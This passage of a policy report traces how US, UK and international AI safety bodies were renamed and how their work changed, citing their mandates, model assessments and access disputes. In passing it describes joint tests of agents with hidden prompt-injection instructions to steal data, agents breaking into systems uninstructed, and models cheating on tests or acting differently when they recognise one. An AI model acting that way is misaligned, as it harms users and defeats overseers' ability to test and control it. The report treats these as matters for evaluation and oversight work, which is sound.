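| Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards | Inherited, with "security" as the stated aim | "SI" for "AI"; "NIST staff" replaces a named laboratory |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Inherited, but focused on "demonstrable risks" | "SI" for "AI" |
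| Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Mostly new | "SI" for "AI" |
| Look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems | New | "SI" for "AI" |
| Develop and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Inherited | Identical |
| Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of international standards | New | "SI" for "AI"; "NIST staff" replaces a named laboratory |

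The phrase "demonstrable risks" did most to narrow the duty the centre had inherited. Lutnick's examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A tester can show today that a model writes working attack code. In June 2025 it was much harder to show that a model would act against its operators outside a laboratory, so the phrase seemed to make loss of control a low priority. But Lutnick's examples did not exclude other risks, and the risks that people can demonstrate change over time. By the summer of 2026 AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems without being instructed to, and in October the centre helped to write guidance on such incidents.

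Bias fell outside the list for another reason. The duty covers only "risks to national security", and Lutnick's department is unlikely to count racial bias in a housing chatbot as such a risk. A demand for demonstrable risks would not exclude this bias, because a tester can show with ordinary methods that a model steers house buyers by race.

The duty to oppose "unnecessary" foreign regulation is the clearest break with the old institute, which had helped to bring other governments' AI safety bodies together. It can also conflict with the centre's testing. If staff find that a model gives real help with a pathogen, their finding is a good argument for the sort of rule that colleagues may have to resist abroad. The centre could accept a rule that its own tests had shown to be necessary. Even so, the duty is an odd one to give the centre, because its findings are useful only if foreign governments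 trust them.

Judging by the mandate, people who saw new priorities in the American renaming had a better case than those who saw them in the British one. Lutnick gave the American centre new work on competition with China and on the interests of American companies, while Peter Kyle mostly narrowed the British institute's remit.

### CAISI at work

By December 2025 the centre was recruiting. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists the work the centre wanted to do, and is the best single description of its programme between the two renamings. President Trump's AI Action Plan had given the centre seventeen tasks. It had offices in San Francisco and Washington, and described itself as "a startup within government".

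Much of the list would have suited the old institute. Staff were to study how easily attackers could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the text it reads (prompt injection), and whether testers could detect back doors in a model. They were also to test how well models could find software flaws and design biological molecules. A good deal of the work was measurement science, such as checking whether one language model can reliably grade another's answers and working out how to state the uncertainty in a score.

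Other entries reflect the new duties. The centre planned to report on how American and foreign models compared, to measure "foreign political bias", and to study how much AI raises productivity. It was looking for software engineers, cyber and biosecurity experts, structural biologists and people who could design sound measurements. The notice did not list specialists in discrimination or in systems that deceive their overseers, although the centre invited applications from anyone with a passion for AI who thought they might fit.

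The centre's agreements went in a similar direction. According to NIST, it promised to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems during procurement, and it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. When the consortium of outside organisations dropped "Safety" from its own name in May 2026, its stated focus became innovation and adoption. Tests for government buyers support adoption, because an agency that can check a product is more likely to buy it, but they can also keep bad products out of government.

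### The turn to Chinese models

As a safety institute, the centre had published tests of American models. The assessments from its time as CAISI that NIST and members of Congress cite are mainly of Chinese models. The centre found serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which a Republican senator later cited as a reason for American businesses to avoid them. In November 2025 the centre tested Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones. The centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

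NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how the centre makes such comparisons. It combines many tests into one scale, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are two models' chances of solving a task and the second model is $D$ points ahead, then

$$\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} = 10^{D/400} \times \frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

If one model solves a task half the time, a model 100 points ahead would solve it about 64% of the time, and a model 400 points ahead about 91% of the time. With a single scale, the centre can say how many months behind a Chinese model is by finding the American model with a similar score and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in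 February. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber.

This is the assessment of international competition that Lutnick asked for. It also produced findings a safety institute would have wanted. GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop a cyber exploit, and it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. It seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. As with any open-weight model, a determined user could remove its safeguards.

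In July 2026 the centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder reported that leading American models achieved a full exploit, meaning that they got their own code to run on the target, in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never did. This was good news for anyone tracking the race with China, but anyone worried about cyberattacks had more reason to be alarmed by the American models.

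One of the centre's new priorities, reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, has already faded. In August 2026 Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing such findings. The Action Plan had asked for them, and the centre had listed the subject among its projects eight months earlier. NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment covers abilities, safeguards and security but not political content. The centre's page still lists the duty to look for foreign influence, so the page is a poor guide to what the centre now publishes.

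### The halt of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and the pause was to last while officials implemented an executive order that Trump had signed the week before. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside government.

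The order moved some of the most sensitive testing elsewhere. It required the Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA director would decide when developers and researchers could see the results. Companies could volunteer their most capable models for government review up to 30 days before wider release.

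Lutnick's list had limited the centre to unclassified evaluations, so another agency would have had to run a classified process in any case. But according to Gizmodo, some officials thought the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing. In July the White House set up a clearinghouse called "Gold Eagle" to find software vulnerabilities and manage access to some advanced models. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* notes that the centre was not on the list of participating agencies. The centre's page still describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, which was a fair description in 2025 but is now doubtful.

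There is a reasonable case for the halt, since a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into computers would help people who want to do so. Senator Ted Budd, the North Carolina Republican who objected, accepted that the NSA had an important part to play. In his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses off insecure Chinese models. He asked for publication "to the extent possible", which would allow officials to withhold the most dangerous details.

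Under the order, the NSA director helps to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and also decides which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch a mistake. It proposes independent checks by research centres that already work under contract for the Defense Department and do not depend on AI developers for money. Extra checks would take time, but the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. The paper suggests a smaller role for NIST, which would publish the criteria by which companies qualify as "trusted partners" with early access to models.

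The framework for these reviews has also stayed secret. The White House finished it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

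This kind of secrecy is much more natural for a security agency than for a safety agency. The federal agency that crash-tests cars publishes its data because drivers and manufacturers can use it and nobody is trying to exploit the weaknesses it reveals. A government that sees a model mainly as a possible weapon has reason to keep the test results secret. In that sense, the halt supports the critics who feared that a turn from safety to security would change the work. But the centre's name is very unlikely to have caused the halt, since at the time it mentioned standards and innovation, both of which would favour publishing.

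### Directors and money

The centre lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left four days after he took charge in April. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House had discovered he had worked at Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* gives a milder account, in which Burns was still going through the hiring process when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead. Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, was doing both jobs.

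Anthropic was at odds with the administration for part of this period, so the Post's account of Burns is plausible. If it is right, political loyalty mattered more than expertise in the choice of director, and nobody could have predicted that from the word "safety". The centre nevertheless kept working with Anthropic. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company's new models because of their cyber abilities and lifted them after about two weeks. Anthropic said that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards, so the centre was still doing unpublished testing, and that testing concerned an important decision about export controls.

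The centre's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The House committee's proposal of $20 million would raise that to about a quarter. With so little money, the centre can lose a line of research when a few staff leave, even if no minister or secretary has decided to end it.

### "Super intelligence"

According to Hendrix, Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" took more than a year to become policy. In December 2025 he tried out "supreme intelligence" while signing another order. On 19 September 2026 he polled Truth Social users on several alternatives. Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that all American documents would use "super intelligence", and wondered aloud whether he had the power to make other countries use it too. His order of 29 September adopted the term across the executive branch, as far as the law permitted,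 on the grounds that it better captured the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

The centre's third name was a by-product of Trump's order, which was not about AI safety bodies. NIST last edited its *Super intelligence* (2017), a nine-year-old web page about AI, the day after Trump signed the order. The NSA's centre for AI security became the Super Intelligence Security Center, and NSA (2026) used that name to announce its part in the October guidance. The National Science Foundation's web page, *Super Intelligence*, calls the foundation a major funder of "SI research".

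The State Department went into the most detail. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that an internal cable in October extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but exempted legal language and historical records. The exceptions are sensible, because changing "artificial intelligence" in a contract might change what the contract covers, and a historian would want to know what officials really wrote.

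The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* applies "SI" retroactively. It presents a July 2025 order on exporting American technology as "The American SI Stack", although nobody in government used the abbreviation that way until fourteen months after the order. NIST's news list uses both "AI" and "SI", and the centre's research blog still has an article about cheating on "AI agent evaluations". The centre's newest draft has "SI" in its title, but the hidden description of the picture on its page still refers to artificial intelligence.

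The change in terminology also affected document numbers. Two of the centre's earlier papers were NIST AI 800-3 and NIST AI 800-4, and its November draft is NIST SP 2400-801. The new numbering does not change the advice in the documents, but anyone looking for the centre's work on one subject over several years now has to search under two abbreviations and two numbering systems.

### Line by line

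The centre's present list of duties has the same six items as Lutnick's, in the same order. It still includes "demonstrable risks", the work on adversaries' systems and the duty to resist foreign regulation. The paragraph about joint work with security agencies is the same word for word because it does not contain "AI".

Apart from "SI", the duties changed in one respect. In 2025 the centre was to work on voluntary standards with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and other parts of the agency, and on international standards with the laboratory. The wording in both passages is now "NIST staff". The change may reflect a reorganisation or just an edit for brevity, and it may predate the new name. The centre is still supposed to get help from the rest of NIST, and the change does not add or remove any subject of its work.

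Lutnick also ended his statement by promising that the centre would stay within NIST and work with other parts of the Commerce Department, including the bureau that enforces export controls. The current page has no such paragraph, which is notable because officials have been asked to report somewhere else.

### Reporting to the White House

In early November 2026, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the agency's story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down findings to suit the AI industry. Others think the centre might gain influence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president.

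The sources were anonymous and had left government, but their story fits other evidence. Reuters had reported that officials from the centre were to move to the White House, and Trump was building a new structure there. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that he announced the force in October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. The arrangement is informal, so the centre's published mandate would not show it.

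Both sides may be right, because a small technical body has more influence if the president's staff read its reports and less independence if they decide what goes into them. While the centre published its assessments, outsiders could compare them with other laboratories' results and notice if something was missing. Without publication, the public has to rely on leaks. The halt in publication therefore makes the reporting line more worrying.

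### Has the centre stopped publishing?

The Associated Press wrote on 8 November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". The centre had helped to issue guidance three weeks earlier, and it released another document for public comment on 24 November. These facts are compatible if "research" means reports on how particular AI models perform. Later in the story, the AP describes the halt more narrowly, as an end to public reports about how safely certain systems were performing.

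The November document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about methods and does not report how much help a particular model gives. NIST's other publications that month do not contradict the Associated Press either. On 2 November it released its report on the May workshop about AI incidents, and on 9 November it released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems, including systems that can act for their users. NIST (2026) credits the catalogue to its own experts on attacks against machine learning and does not mention the centre.

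The July assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are harder to reconcile with the reports of a halt, because the centre published both after the June instruction. Officials may have relaxed the pause, or it may never have applied to Chinese models, whose weaknesses the administration had reason to publicise. The second explanation fits the August letter in which Khanna complained both that officials had blocked reports and that the latest reports on Chinese models left out propaganda. In late November, the July assessment of Kimi K3 was still the most recent model assessment in NIST's list of AI news.

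Some results have reached the public through a company instead. In October Scale published models' scores on DualChem, the chemistry test it had built with the centre. The idea for the partnership dates from the centre's early days as a safety institute, according to FedScoop, and Scale has offered to build similar tests in any field the government chooses. If officials are nervous about government reports but not about company ones, partnerships like this could make some of the results public. But the company would then choose what to publish, and Scale sells testing services to the kind of organisations that build and buy these models.

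NIST, NSA and CISA's October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. These cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and include shutting down unwanted activity, keeping evidence and notifying the government. The guidance's central term is an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody, whether operator or attacker, told it to take, and gets past limits its operator had set.

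A runaway agent is a safety problem in the strict sense, because there is no adversary. The two security agencies and the centre with "innovation" in its name that wrote the guidance treat such an agent much as they would an intruder, with monitoring, containment and forensic evidence. The subject predates the name CAISSI. NIST's invitation to the May workshop said that the results would inform the work of the centre, then called CAISI, and NIST's report on the meeting covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. The summer's incidents probably did more to advance the guidance than the centre's name did.

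### Names and dates

| Date | Change | Name at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | NIST removes safety and fairness terms from research agreements; staff expect large cuts | US AI Safety Institute |
| June 2025 | New duties on foreign models, competition and regulation | CAISI, from the same day |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | Published assessments of Chinese models | CAISI |
| April to July 2026 | Two directors leave | CAISI |
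| June 2026 | Officials halt public model reports; the NSA, Treasury and CISA get classified testing | CAISI |
| August 2026 | White House completes a secret testing framework | CAISI |
| October 2026 | Guidance on agents that act without instructions | CAISSI |
| By November 2026 | Officials report informally to the White House | CAISSI |

Only the new duties of June 2025 closely coincided with a change of name. They support the view that the name CAISI signalled new priorities, and the assessments of Chinese models show that the centre acted on them. The inherited duties and the long-running work on cyberattacks and biology partly support the view that the new name described the work better. "Standards" suits the centre's guidance well, but neither "standards" nor "innovation" indicates that the staff test whether models can help with weapons.

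The name CAISSI came from an order that applied to the whole executive branch. The order would have covered the centre even if its reports had still been coming out every week, so the renaming did not depend on the halt in June, at most four months earlier. The White House reporting line is more plausibly connected to the name, because both came out of Trump's growing personal interest in AI that autumn, but he could have taken closer control of the centre while it was still called CAISI.

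The view that the name CAISI was meant to reassure sceptics inside the administration can explain how the centre survived 2025, but not why officials stopped the reports in 2026. Those officials were worried about what advanced models could do, the same worry that led Biden's government to set up a safety institute.

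## The international network's new name and how Washington responded

The network is a better place than either national body to look for an effect of renaming on Washington, because the United States could have left it at any time. Its ten members, including a government that had turned against the word "safety", also needed a name they could all use.

### From San Francisco to San Diego

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) called for a common technical understanding of AI's risks and their remedies, and a shared approach to AI safety around the world. It also called for countries at every stage of development to share AI's benefits, so encouraging the use of AI was part of the plan from the start.

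According to NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch (2024), the first meeting, in San Francisco, covered synthetic content (images, sound and text made by AI), the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment. Governments and charities promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, whose risks include fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children. The members also agreed on six principles for risk assessment, including that assessments should be comprehensive, transparent and reproducible.

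The emphasis had changed by December 2025, when the UK government announced the network's new name. The government described the network's purpose as building recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do, and linked this to public trust, wider adoption and new jobs. The words "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the announcement, and "safety" appears only in the network's old name.

The government attributed what it called a "re-focus" to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Neither reason does much to explain the new name. Faster progress is a good reason to improve the tests, but not to drop their purpose from the network's name.

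The ten members stayed the same, but two changed roles. The United States had been the first chair, and Britain now became coordinator. Britain's AI Security Institute said in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that, as coordinator, it would turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance during 2026.

### Three joint tests under the old name

The network's first joint test was almost entirely about measurement. In October and November 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes met weekly to compare how they tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the three public tests they used: one of school maths, one of academic knowledge in 14 languages, and one of reading, with some unanswerable questions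 that show how readily a model makes up an answer.

On the maths problems, Singapore's team first got 89.9% and the American team 96.4%. The teams shared their code and found that the gap came from how their software picked out the final answer and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On the reading test, the American team spent longer refining its instructions to the model and got 82.7, against 73.3 for the British team.

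None of these tests measured a serious danger, and the institutes said they were interested in method rather than "safety-oriented results". The network was therefore working on measurement thirteen months before it added the word to its name, which is good evidence that the new name is more accurate.

The second test, finished in time for the Paris summit in February 2025, was closer to the safety focus of the network's old name. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singapore-led study of whether models' safeguards work in ten languages. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking.

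Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In some languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, models warned the user about a harmful request and then gave part of the instructions anyway. Testers who worked only in English would have missed this, so the network's mix of members was useful.

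The third test dealt with AI agents, and members published the first results when they met in Vancouver in July 2025. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) gives the places and dates of all three tests. The participants came from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and Britain led tests of cyber abilities.

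The full report, Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), gives examples of the tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to post messages from a file, one of which contains a password. A safe agent leaves that message out or asks what to do. In a second type of task, the user openly asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In a third, the request is innocent, but a file or web page the agent has to read contains hidden instructions to steal data or money.

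On average across the languages, the better of the two agents passed only about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. These figures reflect more than safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use its tools. Each language had only 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points was about three tasks.

The Canadian team's results in Farsi show how a government that read only such scores might wrongly conclude that Farsi speakers were better protected. On tasks about sensitive information, the weaker model passed about eight percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The team suspected that the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. Both models often started a harmful task in Farsi but failed to finish it because they could not use the tools. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as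 they became more capable.

The participants also used two other models as judges to see whether AI could replace people in marking the results. The judges disagreed with human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases and were usually too lenient, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. One task asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

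In the cyber tests, faults in the simulated computers turned up in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A more capable model could probably have worked around them, but the scores may still have understated what these two could do. Safety and measurement were hard to separate in all of this work, because the members wanted to know whether agents were dangerous and found that they could not yet reliably tell from their tests.

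### San Diego and Seoul

The members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, and published eight points of agreement in February 2026. They agreed that evaluators should say what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, state the uncertainty in their results, and write their main findings so policymakers can understand them. They also agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, as the joint tests had done.

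One question they left open was whether evaluators should use "risk models", which explain how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some participants pointed out that not every evaluation measures a risk. A maths test, for example, does not. But in November 2024 risk assessment had been one of the network's three main subjects, and the members had agreed on principles for it.

They met again in Seoul in July 2026, on the margins of another research conference, with people from industry and civil society. AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists three articles in which members took up questions from San Diego. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a complete product rather than the model inside it. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to start by asking what decision their results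 would affect. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except about details such as test questions on chemical or nuclear weapons. The European Union's AI Office also wrote for the series, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guide, *Best Practice* (2026), at the same time as the Seoul meeting. The members wrote it for third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI models for businesses and governments. Much of the advice is practical. For example, the guide recommends dividing a set of test questions into three parts: a handful to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% to find the instructions that bring out its best performance, and the rest only for the final score. Adjusting the instructions on the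 questions used for the final score would make that score misleadingly high.

The guide also warns that models may cheat, for instance by finding solution files left in the test environment, and may behave differently when they recognise a test. The members present both as reasons a score may not be valid. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test is also a serious safety problem, and an evaluator who follows the guide would be more likely to detect such a model.

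The members limited the guide to automated tests, mainly of what models can do. They left out tests of safeguards, agents, how a model tends to behave, and how much it helps a person with a task, which are some of the most useful tests for judging danger. The omission does not show that they have lost interest. They chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them, and said that later guides might cover the rest. Agents are next on their list.

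### What the members dropped, added and kept

| Subject | Before December 2025 | Since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content | Joint research agenda, with more than $11 million in promised funding | Absent from the eight points and the guide |
| Risk assessment | Joint statement with six principles | No agreement on whether evaluations need risk models |
| Safeguards | Joint test in ten languages | Outside the scope of the first guide |
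| AI agents | Joint test in nine languages, plus cyber tests | Outside the first guide, but next in line |
| Languages and cultures | Part of all three joint tests | One of the eight points |
| Help for third-party evaluators | Not among the launch priorities | Main purpose of the first guide |

Research on synthetic content is the clearest loss, although some members may have continued it at home. South Korea, for example, had promised $1.8 million a year for four years.

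Members have also moved from running tests together to writing advice for others who run them. They completed three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, but their accounts of San Diego and Seoul do not mention a new one. The mission statement had promised common best practices, so this may be a natural next stage. It is also less controversial, since advice on testing does not embarrass a company the way a finding that its agent leaks passwords might.

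The change of vocabulary seems to have reached the technical staff and not just the press office. The guide, which members published seven months after the renaming, hardly uses the word "safety" except in names and titles. Vij and Seah's reports carry the new name on their covers and discuss safety throughout, but both tests took place before the renaming, and the authors may have written much of the text then.

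Some members have also applied the new name to older work. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a web page from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits the February 2025 test to the network under a name the network adopted ten months later. The department updated the page in June 2026. Anyone who counts titles to find out when the work changed would therefore get the wrong date.

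### The United States as a member

The United States stayed in the network but did less of the joint work for a time. It had helped lead the first test but did not take part in the second or third. The second test ended in February 2025, while the American centre was still called a safety institute and its staff were expecting large cuts. The change of government is enough to explain that absence. The third test is also weak evidence about the effect of the new name, because the results came out only weeks after the centre became CAISI, and the participants must have started work earlier.

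In December 2025 the United States hosted the San Diego meeting at which members confirmed the new name. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a statement from February, sets out the administration's aims for membership. The centre was taking part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and would keep pressing for American interests in the network's discussions. These aims differ greatly from the mission statement, which referred to AI that "benefits all of humanity".

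NIST also claimed credit for the network, saying that CAISI had founded it in November 2024, seven months before CAISI was given that name. The government thus presented a project begun under Biden as its own, when it could have joined the meetings quietly. This was probably easier once the word "safety" had been removed from the names of both CAISI and the network.

Washington has also influenced the network's methods through the centre, without holding the chair. NIST noted that the points agreed in San Diego reflected many of the centre's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests. The Seoul guide builds on that draft and cites a joint paper by the American centre and the British institute on how to examine test records.

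American involvement in the Seoul meeting is less clear. The British institute's account lists the United States as a member but does not say who attended, and neither it nor the Canadian page mentions an American article in the series. The American centre was losing its second director of the year that month and had been told to pause its public reports, so a shortage of staff or permission could explain this just as well as a lack of interest could.

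### Did Washington ask for the new name?

Neither the British announcement nor NIST's statement says who proposed the new name. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) gave only the official explanation for dropping the word. The idea that the United States asked for the change is therefore an inference.

It is reasonable to infer that the network dropped "safety" from its name partly to suit Washington. Howard Lutnick had removed the word from the American centre's name six months earlier, and the centre was the host when the network made its change. In February NIST justified American membership by citing Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Officials would have found it harder to justify belonging to a "Network of AI Safety Institutes" that way.

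But Britain, the new coordinator, had also dropped "safety" from its institute's name ten months before the meeting. It had its own reasons to prefer a matching name for the network, and it might have proposed the change because it expected American objections. A British proposal would have left the same public record as a request from Washington.

It is also uncertain whether the Americans returned to active work because of the name. They agreed to host the meeting before the members had confirmed the change, though they may have known it was coming. By then the centre also had the staff to take part and instructions to do so under the Action Plan.

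The benefit also may not last, because the network's name still includes "AI". In October 2026, the State Department told American diplomats to replace that term with "super intelligence".

### The request of September 2026

Nineteen months after it became the AI Security Institute, the British institute lost early access to the most important American models. The first model it missed was Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) that Anthropic said only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

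On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) called the request the institute's second blow of the month.

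The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its head, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who had reportedly told the American centre to pause its public reports in June. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models first "because they're American companies", and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. The aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

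This makes some sense, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in American government networks, and officials would like time to repair those networks before more people have the model. But the British institute could have helped them, because it had experience finding weaknesses in companies' safeguards before release, and two teams usually find more weaknesses than one.

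The institute could still test a model after its public release, but it lost the chance to report a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard in time for the developer to fix it before release. The network's joint work was much less exposed to this loss because members had run the first two joint tests, and the cyber part of the third, on open models that anyone could download.

The institute regained access after 17 days. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), interpreted this as a sign of a softer attitude towards international work on AI safety. Two days earlier Trump's AI task force had told developers they must report security incidents, so the administration's views on safety may have been changing more generally. Neither Trump's representatives nor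 the two companies immediately commented, and the reason for the reversal is still unclear. The institute had the same name throughout, so a name change was not the reason.

### A dispute about control

The episode is strong evidence against the ambitious form of the reassurance view, which holds that Washington would treat a "security" body as a trusted partner. It is only weak evidence against the modest form, that the new name removed one cause of irritation, because the institute might have lost access earlier or for longer under its old name, and there is no way to check.

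The stated reasons for the request were the nationality of the companies and the security of American systems, and these would apply to a foreign laboratory with any name. Unlike Vance in Paris, the official who spoke to Politico did not complain about regulation or excessive caution. Nothing in the request suggests that officials still saw the institute as a safety body under a new name.

Events earlier in the year suggest the White House mainly wanted to control who got access to the strongest models and when. In June the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the administration then asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

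In July the government began deciding which organisations could use the two companies' most advanced models, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* reported that the White House called participation voluntary but that CNBC's sources disagreed. These controls affected American companies that had nothing to do with the politics of the word "safety". A wish to control access explains both the controls and the September request, while a dispute over the British institute's agenda would not explain the controls.

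"Security" may even have been an awkward choice for Britain, because once both governments describe advanced models as a matter of national security, either can argue that it should see its own country's models before its allies do. But the White House would probably have considered Mythos 5.1 sensitive whatever Britain had named its testing body.

American membership of the network takes some officials' time and gives Washington a say in how other countries test AI, so a more agreeable name could well be enough to persuade it to take part. British access to unreleased models is a very different favour, because it puts some of the most valuable and potentially dangerous American technology in foreign hands. The White House withdrew that access as soon as it saw a reason to.

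Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the British institute can no longer take privileged access for granted and should make itself useful in other ways. It already does so through Inspect, its free testing software. Several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, and the network's guide gives it as an example of a suitable tool. Evaluators who depend on Inspect have a practical reason to keep working with the institute, but the White House, which controls early access, does not need the software.

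## Bodies that kept "safety" in their names or never used it

If a body's name reflects its work, the bodies that kept "safety" should have broader programmes than the British institute and the American centre. Their record also shows whether a government had to drop the word to work with the US government.

Six countries still had an AI Safety Institute in late 2026.

| Place | Name in late 2026 | Start | Main duties |
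|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Guides and evaluation tools for companies, standards, advice to ministries |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Research and testing, run from a university |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Research on the risks of advanced AI, joint work with foreign bodies |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Evaluation, policy work, basic research, national security risks |
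| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 (announced) | Safety research shared among universities and other institutions |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 (announced) | Monitoring of risks and harms, testing, advice on law |
| France | INESIA | January 2025 | Evaluation, national security risks, support for regulators |
| Germany | DE-AISI | June 2026 (decided) | Evaluation of advanced models, without regulatory powers |
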